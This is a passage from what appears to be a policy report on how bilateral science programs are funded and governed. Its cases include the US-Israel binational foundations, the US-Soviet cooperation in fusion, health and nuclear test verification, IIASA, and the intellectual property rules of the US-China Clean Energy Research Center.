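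An endowment keeps its value only if the program reinvests part of the return. Suppose a fund starts the year with a certain capital. It earns a return and pays for grants, and by the end of the year its capital has to have grown by the rate of inflation. What it can spend is whatever is left over:

*sustainable yearly spending = capital × (return − inflation)*

For example, suppose two governments want a fund that can spend $20 million a year, and they expect a return of 6% and inflation of 2.5%. The difference is 3.5%, so the fund needs $20 million divided by 0.035, or about $571 million. In the first year it earns $34.3 million, spends $20 million and keeps $14.3 million. Its capital has then grown 2.5%, to about $586 million, so it can spend $20.5 million the next year, and its grants can keep up with prices indefinitely at those rates.

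Leaving out inflation and dividing $20 million by 0.06 gives a fund of only $333 million. That fund could also pay $20 million every year, but the payment would never rise, and after 28 years it would buy half as much. Roughly the same thing has happened at the US-Israel foundation.

The amount needed also depends heavily on the rate of return. The governments would need $800 million at 5% and more than $1.3 billion at 4%. Both figures would be higher if research costs rose faster than consumer prices, as they often do.

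On the same assumptions of 6% and 2.5%, a $100 million endowment could sustainably spend only $3.5 million a year. To spend $17 million a year, it would need about $486 million. So the foundation can run a program of its present size on a 1984 endowment largely because Israel subsidizes it. A similar fund without a generous custodian would have shrunk to a small travel program or spent its capital.

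The main political weakness of an endowment is that legislators have to approve a very large sum at the start, and most of them will be out of office when it produces results. Afterwards nobody has to make a decision about the fund, which protects it from hostile politicians but also lets friendly ones forget about it. Israel agreed to provide extra yearly money for the foundations from 2012 to 2016, but the United States had still not decided whether to match it when the Economic Strategy Institute wrote its study.

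### The joint program with the National Science Foundation

The foundation responded to its shrinking income by adding parallel funding. It began a joint program with the NSF in 2012, and the two signed a five-year memorandum in 2013 and renewed it in 2018. Cora Marrett, then the NSF's acting director, presented the first joint programs, in chemistry, biology and computer science, as a way to do more when budgets were tight (*Remarks at the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation Dinner*, 2014). By 2022 the program covered 28 NSF divisions.

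Under what funders call a lead agency model, an American and an Israeli scientist submit a joint proposal, the American to the NSF and the Israeli to the binational foundation. Only the NSF's panels evaluate it, occasionally with Israeli reviewers. If they approve it, the NSF pays the American and the binational foundation pays the Israeli, using money from the Israeli government rather than the endowment.

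The model solves a problem with parallel funding. If each country ran its own competition and independently accepted a quarter of proposals, only about 6% of joint projects would get money from both. But the model requires Israel to let an American agency decide how to spend Israeli money. An ally can accept that fairly easily. Two rivals would probably have to use a joint review panel, which is slower, or take turns as the lead agency.

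The sums are now large compared with the endowment's income. Israel's Council for Higher Education set aside about $56 million over five years, according to JNS's *Council for Higher Education earmarks $56 million for joint US-Israel research program*. The Jewish Virtual Library expects the NSF to spend at least $25 million a year on the American partners, compared with about $11 million from Israel, mainly because Israeli salaries and overheads are lower. In 2021 the foundation gave out $29.25 million in 179 grants, according to JNS's *US and Israel celebrate 50 years of scientific partnership*. Its regular budget can have covered only about $20 million of this, so roughly a third probably depended on yearly decisions by the Israeli government.

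Either government could end the joint program much more easily than the endowment. The NSF could leave the foundation out of its next call for proposals, or the Israeli council could decline to renew its funding. Neither step would require ending a treaty or dividing up capital. The endowment's regular grants would continue, however, which is a good reason for a program to have both an endowment and renewable funding.

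### How quickly yearly money can stop

Funding that is renewed each year can be cut even between close allies. In early 2025 the Trump administration canceled nearly 40 State Department grants to Israeli institutions, worth $13 million, in a much wider round of cuts. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department foreign aid cuts slashed $13 million in Israel grants* (2025), most of the grants were for agricultural research, such as hardier crops and better use of water, and others were for work on desalination and bird flu. The public learned of the cancellations from a spreadsheet that the department had sent to Congress. The spreadsheet did not list the accounts that had paid for the research, so the cuts do not show that the binational foundations lost money.

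These cuts do not seem to have been aimed at Israel. A few of the grants may have conflicted with the administration's policies on diversity or climate change, but most were part of a budget it wanted to shrink. An endowment protects a program from incidental cuts like these as well as from deliberate attacks, and incidental cuts are probably the greater danger for a program between friendly governments.

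In August 2026 a US appeals court upheld an order against mass freezes of grants that agencies had already issued (American Institute of Physics, *The Week of August 17, 2026*, 2026). The ruling helps scientists who already have grants, but it does not require Congress to fund new ones.

Even the largest American commitments to Israel depend on yearly votes. The two governments set out military aid in long-term memoranda, and in June 2026 they were reportedly negotiating a fourth. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026) notes that these memoranda are not legally binding and that Congress still has to appropriate the money. Congress has largely done so in the past. A five- or ten-year pledge to a research program would have the same legal weakness, and far fewer members of Congress would care about keeping it.

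### The dispute over the occupied territories

In June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights, among other territories. The agreements that set up the three US-Israel foundations barred support for projects in these territories or on subjects that mainly concerned them. The United States regarded the status of the land as a matter for peace talks and did not want to imply otherwise through its research funding. Israel disagreed about the land but accepted the restriction, and the foundations stayed out of the dispute for almost fifty years.

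On October 28, 2020, six days before the US presidential election, the two governments signed a protocol that removed the restriction. They held the ceremony in Ariel, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank that has a university. The protocol took effect on December 31 (U.S. State Department, *Foreign assistance*, 2020), three weeks before Joe Biden became president. Ariel University then received five grants, four in 2021 and one in 2022, for work on subjects such as stem cells and cancer.

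In June 2023, the Biden administration used an internal instruction to reverse the policy, which the previous administration had introduced through a signed protocol. Axios' *Biden admin reverses Trump policy that allowed funding to research* (2023) reported that officials had decided on the reversal soon after Biden took office but did not act until researchers at an institute in the settlements applied for a grant. The State Department then told other American agencies that scientific cooperation in the territories was "inconsistent with U.S. foreign policy".

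The rule made little practical difference and mainly affected Ariel University. The science foundation alone made 186 new regular grants in 2021 and 2022, so five grants to Ariel would have been a very small share even if all of them had come from it. The Hebrew University, part of which is in East Jerusalem, had received hundreds of grants since 1973 under the old restriction and expected no trouble. The Times of Israel's *US cuts science, tech cooperation with Israeli institutions in the West Bank* reports that Israel's foreign minister, Eli Cohen, objected to the decision but said Israel had fully reimbursed those who lost money in similar cases.

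The political reaction was out of proportion to this narrow limit on a few grants. Senator Ted Cruz's office published a letter to Biden complaining that officials had not formally notified Congress, and warning that any more such policies would risk a "full rupture" with the State Department. David Friedman, who had signed the 2020 agreement as US ambassador, accused the administration of embracing the movement to boycott Israel. If so small a change brought this response, an attempt to close the foundation would have been very damaging politically.

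The most careful case against the reversal, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Biden Administration Ends Support for Research in the West Bank*, argued that nobody could identify any harm from the research at Ariel, that Palestinians gained nothing from the ban, and that a few grants would not affect who eventually governed the city. All of this may be true, but the American objection was that official funding would treat the settlements as part of Israel, not that the research itself did harm. The organizers of the 2020 ceremony seem to have agreed about the symbolism, since they chose to hold it in Ariel.

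Other programs can learn most from the original restriction, which let two governments that disagreed about territory run a program together by leaving the territory out. It excluded very little research, and neither government had to concede anything. Once the governments lifted it, each new American administration had a reason to revisit the foundation's rules. The endowment kept the dispute from threatening grants to everyone else, but it could not prevent changes to the rules, because control over capital is separate from control over who may apply.

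### Since October 2023

The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, put Israeli universities under great strain and made American support for Israel much more controversial, but the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation kept operating. In April 2024, the announcements on its home page were about a travel grant deadline and an office closure for Passover.

The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) was still making awards in the summer of 2026. Tel Aviv University's *Gray Faculty Researchers Awarded US-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) Grants* (2026) lists medical researchers among the new recipients. According to the university's *NSF-BSF program in Statistics* (2026), the foundation's joint program with the NSF has a statistics deadline in December 2026 and offers the Israeli partner $114,000 a year for experimental work. The usual figure in 2022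 was $80,000. The foundation has also opened a 2026 call with the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which, like the NSF, pays its own half.

The endowment probably helped, since Congress did not have to vote on the regular grants during the war. But the parallel programs, which did need new money from both governments, also continued. It is also easier to keep paying grants than to keep finding willing partners. If American scientists had become reluctant to work with Israelis, the foundation could still have spent its whole budget by funding a larger share of fewer proposals. The number of applications would therefore be a better test of scientists' willingness to collaborate than the number of awards.

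### The sister foundations and other funds

The two governments set up the Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation (BIRD) in 1976 with $60 million and a similar agricultural fund (BARD) in 1977 with $80 million. In 1984 they raised each endowment to $110 million, according to the Economic Strategy Institute, although the U.S. Commerce Department's *Israel Country Commercial Guide* gives $100 million for BARD. Israel seems to have custody here too, since an Israeli law summarized by FAOLEX, a United Nations database of food and farming laws, authorizes the Bank of Israel to accept BARD's deposits.

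BIRD supports pairs of companies, one from each country, and pays up to half the cost of developing a product. Companies whose products succeed repay their grants, and by the time of the Economic Strategy Institute's study they had returned $91 million. This gives BIRD a second source of income that grows with its successes. This repayment model would not suit basic research or most safety research, which rarely produces anything to sell. BIRD has kept going through the war. BIRD Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) called the year "exceptionally productive". In May 2026 its board approved $7.5 million for seven projects, according to BIRD Foundation's *From smart agriculture to mental health* (2026).

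The agricultural fund divides each project's budget equally between the American and Israeli scientists. At the time of the study, its endowment was similar in size to the science foundation's, but it gave out about $7 million a year, less than half as much. The gap suggests that an endowment's income can depend heavily on the terms its custodian offers.

Germany and Israel created a foundation in 1986, and it had an endowment of €211 million when the Economic Strategy Institute described it. That was more than the United States or Israel had been willing to put into any of their three joint foundations, and Israeli researchers spoke well of it. It shows that the endowment model can work for another pair of countries. But West Germany had strong historical reasons to support Israel, so it is weak evidence of how two governments that distrust each other would behave.

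The Indo-US Science and Technology Forum is a more interesting case because India and the United States were not allies. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States responded with sanctions that also restricted contact with Indian scientists and laboratories. The two governments agreed to set up the forum in March 2000, when Bill Clinton visited India and some of the sanctions were still in force. They fund it jointly, and it is based in New Delhi. The forum is good evidence that governments can use science to repair a relationship, but weaker evidence that a joint fund can survive a worsening one, because relations improved quickly after the agreement and the United States lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001.

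### Did the endowment or the alliance keep the foundations alive?

The Israeli case may offer limited lessons because the United States might have supported these foundations however they were funded. It had given Israel $174 billion in aid and missile defense funding by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). The American half of a $100 million endowment is tiny by comparison. No American administration has tried to close the foundation, so its defenses have never faced a determined opponent.

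How Israel funds its other partnerships also supports the objection. It has set up shared funds with Canada, Singapore and South Korea, but uses parallel funding with China, India, Brazil and several others. If governments create shared funds mainly with partners they already trust, those funds will last longer even if sharing the money makes no difference. The pattern is not perfect, since Israel also uses parallel funding with Australia, which is about as friendly as Canada.

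A fairer test compares programs within the same alliance, some with endowments and some without. In the 1990s the United States and Israel set up a joint technology commission with $15 million from each government, spread over three years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israel Science and Technology Foundation*. The two countries also had an agreement on basic energy research, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement between the Department of Energy of the United States of America* lists as expired. The grants that the State Department canceled in 2025 are a third example. The same alliance supported all three and the foundations, but it did not guarantee the three lasting money.

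These comparisons are only suggestive, because the governments may have endowed the programs they cared about most and meant the others to be temporary. The NSF program has also lasted more than a decade without an endowment. On balance, the alliance probably explains why the foundations got their capital and why nobody tried to take it away. The endowment better explains how the science foundation survived four decades in which neither government added to its capital. A program that needed a new vote every year could easily have lapsed in that time without either government deciding to end it.

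Rivals would have to decide where to keep the money, a problem the United States and Israel never had. An endowment in either country would be open to seizure or sanctions, and one in a neutral country would still need both governments to approve the payments. Parallel funding avoids this problem and lets each government tell its critics that it gives the other side no money. But either government can stop paying at any time, so the research has to be valuable enough to both that neither wants to.

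## Choosing topics: what the United States and the Soviet Union studied together

The United States and the Soviet Union relied mostly on parallel funding, and their programs faced more political strain than those of any other pair. Each country had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other, and after 1979 the American government was also looking for ways to punish the Soviet government. The Americans stopped some joint research and kept the rest. Their choices are probably the best evidence of which subjects armed rivals can study together.

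### Early exchanges, polio and smallpox

The two governments signed their first exchange agreement in January 1958, and their science academies added a program of visits by leading scientists in 1959. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Soviet government mainly wanted exchanges about technology, while the American government mainly wanted cultural ones. American officials often withheld approval for a technology visit until the Soviets accepted a cultural one. Outside the academies' program, this bargaining influenced the choice of subjects more than science did.

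Work on a polio vaccine met a need in both countries. Albert Sabin, an American virologist, had developed a vaccine from weakened live virus, but so many American children had already received Jonas Salk's vaccine that he could not easily test his own at home. Polio was spreading in the Soviet Union. Sabin gave his virus strains to the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov, who produced the vaccine in Moscow and helped run trials on more than ten million people in 1959. Many American doctors distrusted the Soviet results until Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, inspected the trials for the World Health Organization and reported that they were sound. The United States licensed the vaccine in the early 1960s.

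In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Because the WHO ran the campaign, each superpower could contribute without appearing to help the other. Even this subject was of military interest, since the Soviet military was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years.

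### The agreements of 1972–74

Joint research grew quickly after Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev began holding summits. Between 1972 and 1974 the two governments signed eleven agreements, on general science and technology, health, the environment, space, atomic energy, other forms of energy, agriculture, the oceans, transportation, housing and artificial hearts. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger promoted them as visible proof that relations were improving.

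This political purpose brought in money but led to some poor choices of projects. In a review late in the Carter administration, American agencies found that officials had approved many projects to serve détente, the easing of tensions, rather than for their scientific value. The general science agreement alone had eleven working groups. *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey's review of a book-length evaluation of that agreement, reports that a few groups soon produced respectable results, while several others had little to show by the end.

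American agencies and academies evaluated the cooperation more than 25 times in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to the National Research Council, they largely agreed that the best projects had a narrow focus and specific objectives, in fields where the two countries had roughly equal expertise. In 1985 the White House science office rated the Soviets as comparable to Americans in mathematics, laser physics and several branches of theoretical physics, but weaker in computer science, molecular biology and most experimental work.

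### Fusion and the T-3 measurement

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires a plasma, or electrically charged gas, at many millions of degrees. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept their fusion research secret, partly because a fusion machine might produce material for bombs. All three progressed much more slowly than they had hoped. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's work in a lecture at a British nuclear laboratory, and in 1958 all three countries made most of their research public at a conference in Geneva. Since nobody had a working machine, secrecy had protected very little while keeping each country from learning from the others' ideas.

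Ten years later, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet scientists announced results from T-3, a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. The design had grown out of a proposal by Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm. The Soviet team reported a temperature of 10 million degrees and said that the plasma had held its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times longer than in any other machine. Western scientists were skeptical because the team had inferred the temperature from magnetic measurements, and a small number of unusually fast electrons could have made the plasma seem hotter than it was.

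Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, then invited a British team to measure the temperature itself. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how five people from the Culham laboratory arrived in Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They opened the machine to fit windows and fired a laser through the plasma. The plasma's electrons scatter the laser light and, because they are moving, shift its color slightly. In a hotter plasma, the electrons move faster and spread the colors more, and the temperature rises with the square of the spread.

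By early August the team had taken readings from 88 plasma shots. Their paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), gives temperatures of up to 1,000 electronvolts, or nearly 12 million degrees, which agreed with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible. Princeton immediately decided to convert its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and the converted machine matched the T-3 results six months later. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also switched to the Soviet design.

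The measurement was convincing because the British visitors brought their own instrument and did not depend on any Soviet data or theory. Western laboratories could therefore accept the result without deciding whether Soviet scientists were honest or competent. Artsimovich's invitation was also evidence of his confidence, since a low reading would have embarrassed him in front of his whole field. For the British, the trip was a high-profile test of their laser technique. The visit persuaded American scientists to spend US money on a Soviet idea, though it did not make anyone trust the Soviet government.

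The British visit made American cooperation easier. Under the 1973 agreement on atomic energy, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint fusion committee, which planned workshops and exchanges of scientists between laboratories. Both countries now had tokamaks, so their scientists could compare results from similar machines.

### What the United States cut after 1979

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following month the Soviet government exiled Sakharov, its best-known critic, to Gorky. The American government sharply reduced its support for joint research. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended workshops and new initiatives with its Soviet counterpart for six months, but the suspension lasted until 1985. The Academy let scientists decide as a matter of conscience whether to take part in individual visits, and these continued.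 It also exempted a new series of talks on nuclear arms control, which it considered too important to stop.

The United States made more cuts after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. It held Moscow responsible and let the agreements on space, energy, and general science and technology lapse in 1982. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, the United States ended talks on renewing the transportation agreement.

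Activity under the remaining agreements had fallen to less than 20% of its 1979 level, according to a State Department report from about 1984 in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file. The report also compares American participation in 1982 with 1979, but it gives no separate figures for space or housing.

| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | What happened to it by early 1984 |
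|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, including fusion | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial hearts (two agreements) | 54% | Extended to 1987 |
| Transportation | 50% | Renewal talks ended |
| Environment | 45% | Extended to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, mostly inactive |
| General science and technology | 11% | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Oceans | 5% | Extended to December 1984 |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed in 1982 |

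Timing alone does not explain these differences. The United States let the energy agreement expire on June 28, 1982. Judging by its later expiry date, the agreement on artificial hearts came up for renewal the same day, and the United States extended it for five years. Since the same administration made both decisions while angry about the same events, the subject must have mattered, although officials may also have found it easier to drop an agreement under which nothing was happening.

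The percentages measure how many people took part, not what the work produced. Participation in ocean research fell to 5%, but 13 American scientists sailed on a Soviet ship in a joint voyage in 1982, which saved the American ocean agency about $1.25 million. Joint work also sometimes continued after an agreement ended. American equipment flew on a Soviet research satellite in December 1983, a year and a half after the space agreement had lapsed.

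The surviving agreements suffered from neglect. Because the United States had banned high-level contacts, it could not appoint a new co-chair for the environmental program, and its environmental agency struggled to organize even routine business. The report warned that projects would finish over the next three years and nobody would start new ones. The academies' exchanges also shrank, from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, which the National Research Council blames on budget cuts at the National Science Foundation.

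### From the Geneva summit to ITER

Joint research on fusion survived this period better than work on almost any other subject. Besides the work under the atomic energy agreement, Soviet, American, European and Japanese scientists had been meeting in Vienna since 1979 to study the design of a large shared tokamak. So when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they had available a peaceful project that scientists on both sides already understood. Their joint statement called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion.

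The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing the ITER reactor together in 1988. Russia took over the Soviet role after 1991. The United States left at the end of the 1990s, mainly because Congress objected to the cost, and returned in 2003. In 2006, seven members, including China and India, signed the agreement to build the reactor in France.

Fusion suited rivals partly because no company was about to sell a fusion power plant, so neither side was giving away a market by cooperating. The machines were also expensive enough to make sharing attractive. But when commercial use is far off, it is easy to let a project fall behind. Bucknall and colleagues noted in 2025 that ITER was nine years behind schedule and that private companies were on track to overtake it.

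### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments cooperated on nuclear weapons themselves. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country estimated the size of the other's tests from a distance, using seismic sensors. Scientists convert the strength of the signal into an explosive yield with a formula fitted to tests of known size:

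*magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the local rock*

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how much depended on the correction. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. For Soviet tests, American analysts used only about half the correction that the data suggested, so as not to underestimate them. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, for which several technical reviews found no basis.

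The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates of a nuclear test's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed at which it shortens gives the yield. To compare the methods, each government agreed to let the other's scientists measure one of its tests, in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14.

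The cooperation went surprisingly well. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviets had invited the Americans to bring their own rig to Semipalatinsk to drill the hole to American standards. On the day of the second test, the White House declared the experiment a success for CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty came into force in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the tests as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together. The contacts they made helped start the laboratories' much larger program after the Soviet collapse.

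In Nevada, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic sensors, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons. Both methods could have been working properly, because CORRTEX had a claimed margin of error of about 30%. But the result undermined the claim that CORRTEX was clearly better than the seismic sensors.

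van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials liked CORRTEX for its weaknesses. It needs a hole beside the bomb before the test, so it cannot detect a secret one and would be no use for enforcing a complete ban, which the administration did not want. A former Pentagon official said much the same in 1988. Both writers had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that had set up its own sensors in Kazakhstan. Their technical case is still strong, and the research office of the US Congress reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

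Sensors inside the Soviet Union could have considerably improved seismic estimates of a test's yield, because they can pick up several kinds of wave. A single method with an uncertainty factor of 2 would usually put a 150-kiloton test between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining *n* independent methods of equal quality reduces the factor from 2 to 2^(1/√*n*), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The environmental group reached an agreement with the Soviet academy in 1986, and a joint program of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the academy followed in 1988. By the early 1990s the joint program had eleven stations running in the former Soviet Union and seven more on the way. The seismologists' work produced a more durable research program than the official experiment did, although the experiment had more political effect.

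T-3 and the nuclear tests both show the value of letting a rival bring its own instruments. Fusion scientists agreed before the T-3 measurements that scattered laser light was a fair test of temperature. But a good measurement did not end the argument over the nuclear tests, because the two governments had not agreed on how to measure a bomb's yield, and some American officials had political reasons for preferring one method.

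### An institute for harmless subjects

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) avoided sensitive subjects altogether. Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed it in 1966 as a place where researchers from East and West could study problems common to all advanced economies, such as pollution and traffic. Scientific organizations from twelve countries founded it in 1972. It was based near Vienna and had a Soviet chairman and an American director.

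*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998), a history by one of the institute's staff, describes how the first director, Howard Raiffa, chose topics. No project appealed to every member, so he assembled a mixture with something for each. He preferred long-range questions because governments were less likely to interfere with them, and he kept a group working purely on methods as a fallback in case they did. The institute did no confidential research, and in 1974 its governing council rejected even a summer exercise related to negotiations on the law of the sea as too political.

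IIASA's caution did not protect it. In 1981 a British magazine accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned. The Reagan administration had meanwhile proposed halving the National Science Foundation's international budget, and the foundation chose to stop funding IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and the poor quality of the institute's research. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again for 1983, adding national security as a reason. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the classified evidence and still wanted to stay in IIASA, but the White House refused, partly because of events in Poland.

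The institute's work gave little support to the charge of spying. Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who had worked with researchers there, called the charge laughable in a newspaper column, noting that the staff studied acid rain and had antiquated computers. The charge of poor research was harder to answer, because nobody can quickly check a long-range model of world energy the way the British checked T-3.

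The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) survived because it was formally nongovernmental. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the US membership in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the US dues. The Soviet Union, which had nearly left too, paid $1.92 million, the same as its 1982 dues. When the US government began considering grants for individual projects, each security review took more than a year, and the White House rejected the first proposal in March 1987. In December 1989, the George H. W. Bush administration, which wanted research on climate change and the reform of communist economies, decided to return. The Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992.

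IIASA has since become a model for AI proposals. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* suggests a similar joint institute for AI safety, and argues that openness kept espionage from becoming a major problem at IIASA. That is probably true of espionage itself, but suspicion of it was one reason IIASA lost its American funding for most of a decade, even though it had no secrets to steal. IIASA's other members kept it going, and a purely US-China institute would have none.

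### Did the Soviet side gain more?

Critics of the exchanges argued that the Soviet Union was using them to learn about American military technology. *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives examples. In 1976–77 Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute that trained military researchers, studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. He continued to work on such weapons after he returned home. Another visitor studied low-flying craft of a kind that interested the Soviet military.

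The critics had good reason to argue that exchanges could help the Soviets even if, as defenders often said, American research was already public. Soviet theory was strong, but Soviet engineers struggled to turn it into working equipment. They lacked know-how, which people mostly pick up by working beside someone who has it. The exchanges were also lopsided. The Soviets mainly sent scientists and engineers, while the typical American on a long visit was a graduate student or young lecturer in Soviet politics, history or languages. Soviet visitors faced strict secrecy rules at home, and the scientists Americans most wanted to meet often could not travel.

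Even supporters accepted part of this. In 1977 an Academy panel chaired by Carl Kaysen surveyed more than 100 American participants and found that Americans had probably taught more than they learned. A second panel, under Dale Corson, concluded in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful technology from the United States and had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to collect information. But the panel found that universities and open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part of the loss. The later evaluations agreed that leaks through the exchanges were minimal, largely because the two countries had rarely cooperated on militarily significant subjects.

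The Americans also gained from the joint work. In August 1982 two plant experts spent four weeks in the Soviet Union collecting more than 500 varieties of wild grasses and legumes to test in the dry pastures of the American Southwest, at a cost of about $9,300. According to the file in the Reagan Library, a joint project on polymer concrete helped its American participant win a contract to build MX missile bases.

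The critics were right about the visits to engineering departments, but their case against jointly planned research is much weaker. Gubin's subject served one side's military and gave his hosts little in return. A joint committee would have had reason to reject it, because each side could ask what it would gain.

### Which subjects lasted

Many of the subjects that lasted dealt with a danger both countries faced, such as disease, pollution or nuclear war. A shared danger gives each government a selfish reason to help the other succeed, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to last. Particle physics addressed no such danger, yet it continued under the atomic energy agreement, which kept three quarters of its American participants. A shared danger is also a weak reason to cooperate once one partner looks like the source of it. The transportation agreement ended because the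 Soviet Union had shot down an airliner, even though safe air travel was plainly in both countries' interest.

The polio trials worked because the two countries had complementary strengths, with American virus strains and a Soviet population that needed a vaccine. American oceanographers valued Soviet ships for the same reason. This is consistent with the evaluators' preference for equal expertise, since equally skilled partners can have different equipment or patients. But even a favorable agreement could end. The White House let the space agreement lapse to punish Moscow over Poland, although the State Department thought the agreement clearly favored the United States.

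It also helps if outsiders can check the results. A government can then defend the work by pointing to a temperature or a falling number of polio cases, without vouching for its rival's honesty. IIASA is the main counterexample, since it lasted even though its results were often hard to check. The dispute over nuclear tests shows another limit, since Soviet explosions were measurable all along, but measurements settled little while the two governments disagreed about the method.

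Officials asked most often about low military value, but the record only partly supports it as a condition for choosing topics. It limited leaks and probably helped health and environmental research survive. Yet IIASA lost its American funding despite having almost no military value, while the Joint Verification Experiment took place inside nuclear test sites. That experiment was acceptable because each side could decide in advance what the other would see, and because knowing the size of a bomb does not help anyone build one. It may be more useful for rivals to ask whether the particular facts they exchange would help either side win a war.

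These conditions explain little about how a government chooses what to cut. In 1982 the White House wanted to show displeasure by dropping agreements that few people at home would defend. American agencies and voters supported the work on heart disease and river pollution, but the energy program had no American participants left to object.

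## Protecting patents and sensitive knowledge in joint work

In the 1970s, no one was close to selling fusion power plants, so the United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to argue over fusion patents. But when the United States and China decided to study clean energy together in 2009, companies were already selling batteries, insulation and power plant equipment, and American companies worried about losing technology to Chinese competitors. So before the research began, the two governments agreed on who would own any inventions.

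The US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced that November, began with three consortia, on coal, energy-efficient buildings and clean vehicles. Each consortium had one lead institution in the United States and one in China. The center had no building of its own, and universities, government laboratories and companies carried out the projects. It later added consortia on trucks and on water and energy.

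The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014* gives a budget of $150 million over five years. Each country provided half, and companies and other partners contributed half of the total. If the split between government and partners was the same in both countries, each government paid about $37.5 million, or $7.5 million a year. The center used parallel funding, but critics could still worry about what the Chinese laboratories were learning.

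### Who owned what

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Protocol for Cooperation on a Clean Energy Research Center*, which the two sides signed in November 2009, sets the basic intellectual property terms in an annex. Each consortium then negotiated a more detailed contract called a Technology Management Plan, which every new participant had to accept. Partners in a single project could add their own agreement.

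The rules distinguish background intellectual property, which a partner brings to a project, from foreground intellectual property, which the project creates.

| Intellectual property | Owner | Who else may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The partner that brought it | Only those to whom the owner chooses to give a license |
| Invention by people from one country | Their employer | Participants from the other country, if the two sides agree on a license |
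| Invention by people from both countries | Both employers | Each owner controls its use at home; they decide together about other countries |
| Improvement to background | The improver's employer, unless a contract gives it to someone else | Depends on the contract and on who made it |

The energy policy scholar Joanna Lewis (2014), in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*, told a congressional commission that the owner of an invention from one country had to negotiate in good faith over a nonexclusive license, which would let the owner license others too. This duty is fairly weak, since partners can negotiate honestly and still disagree about the price. The buildings consortium's own summary, CERC-BEE's *Intellectual Property*, describes a stronger right to obtain such a license when the project was jointly funded.

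Partners had to agree on a plan before starting a project, so they settled ownership before anyone knew which inventions would be valuable. That is probably when it is easiest to agree. The coal consortium's leaders took until August 2011 to sign their Technology Management Plan, though they had signed their research plan in January. The two governments endorsed the Technology Management Plan on September 23, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* (2011). The endorsement was meant to make the plan enforceable. It also meant that an American company could complain to the Chinese government if a Chinese partner broke the plan, because that government had approved the terms.

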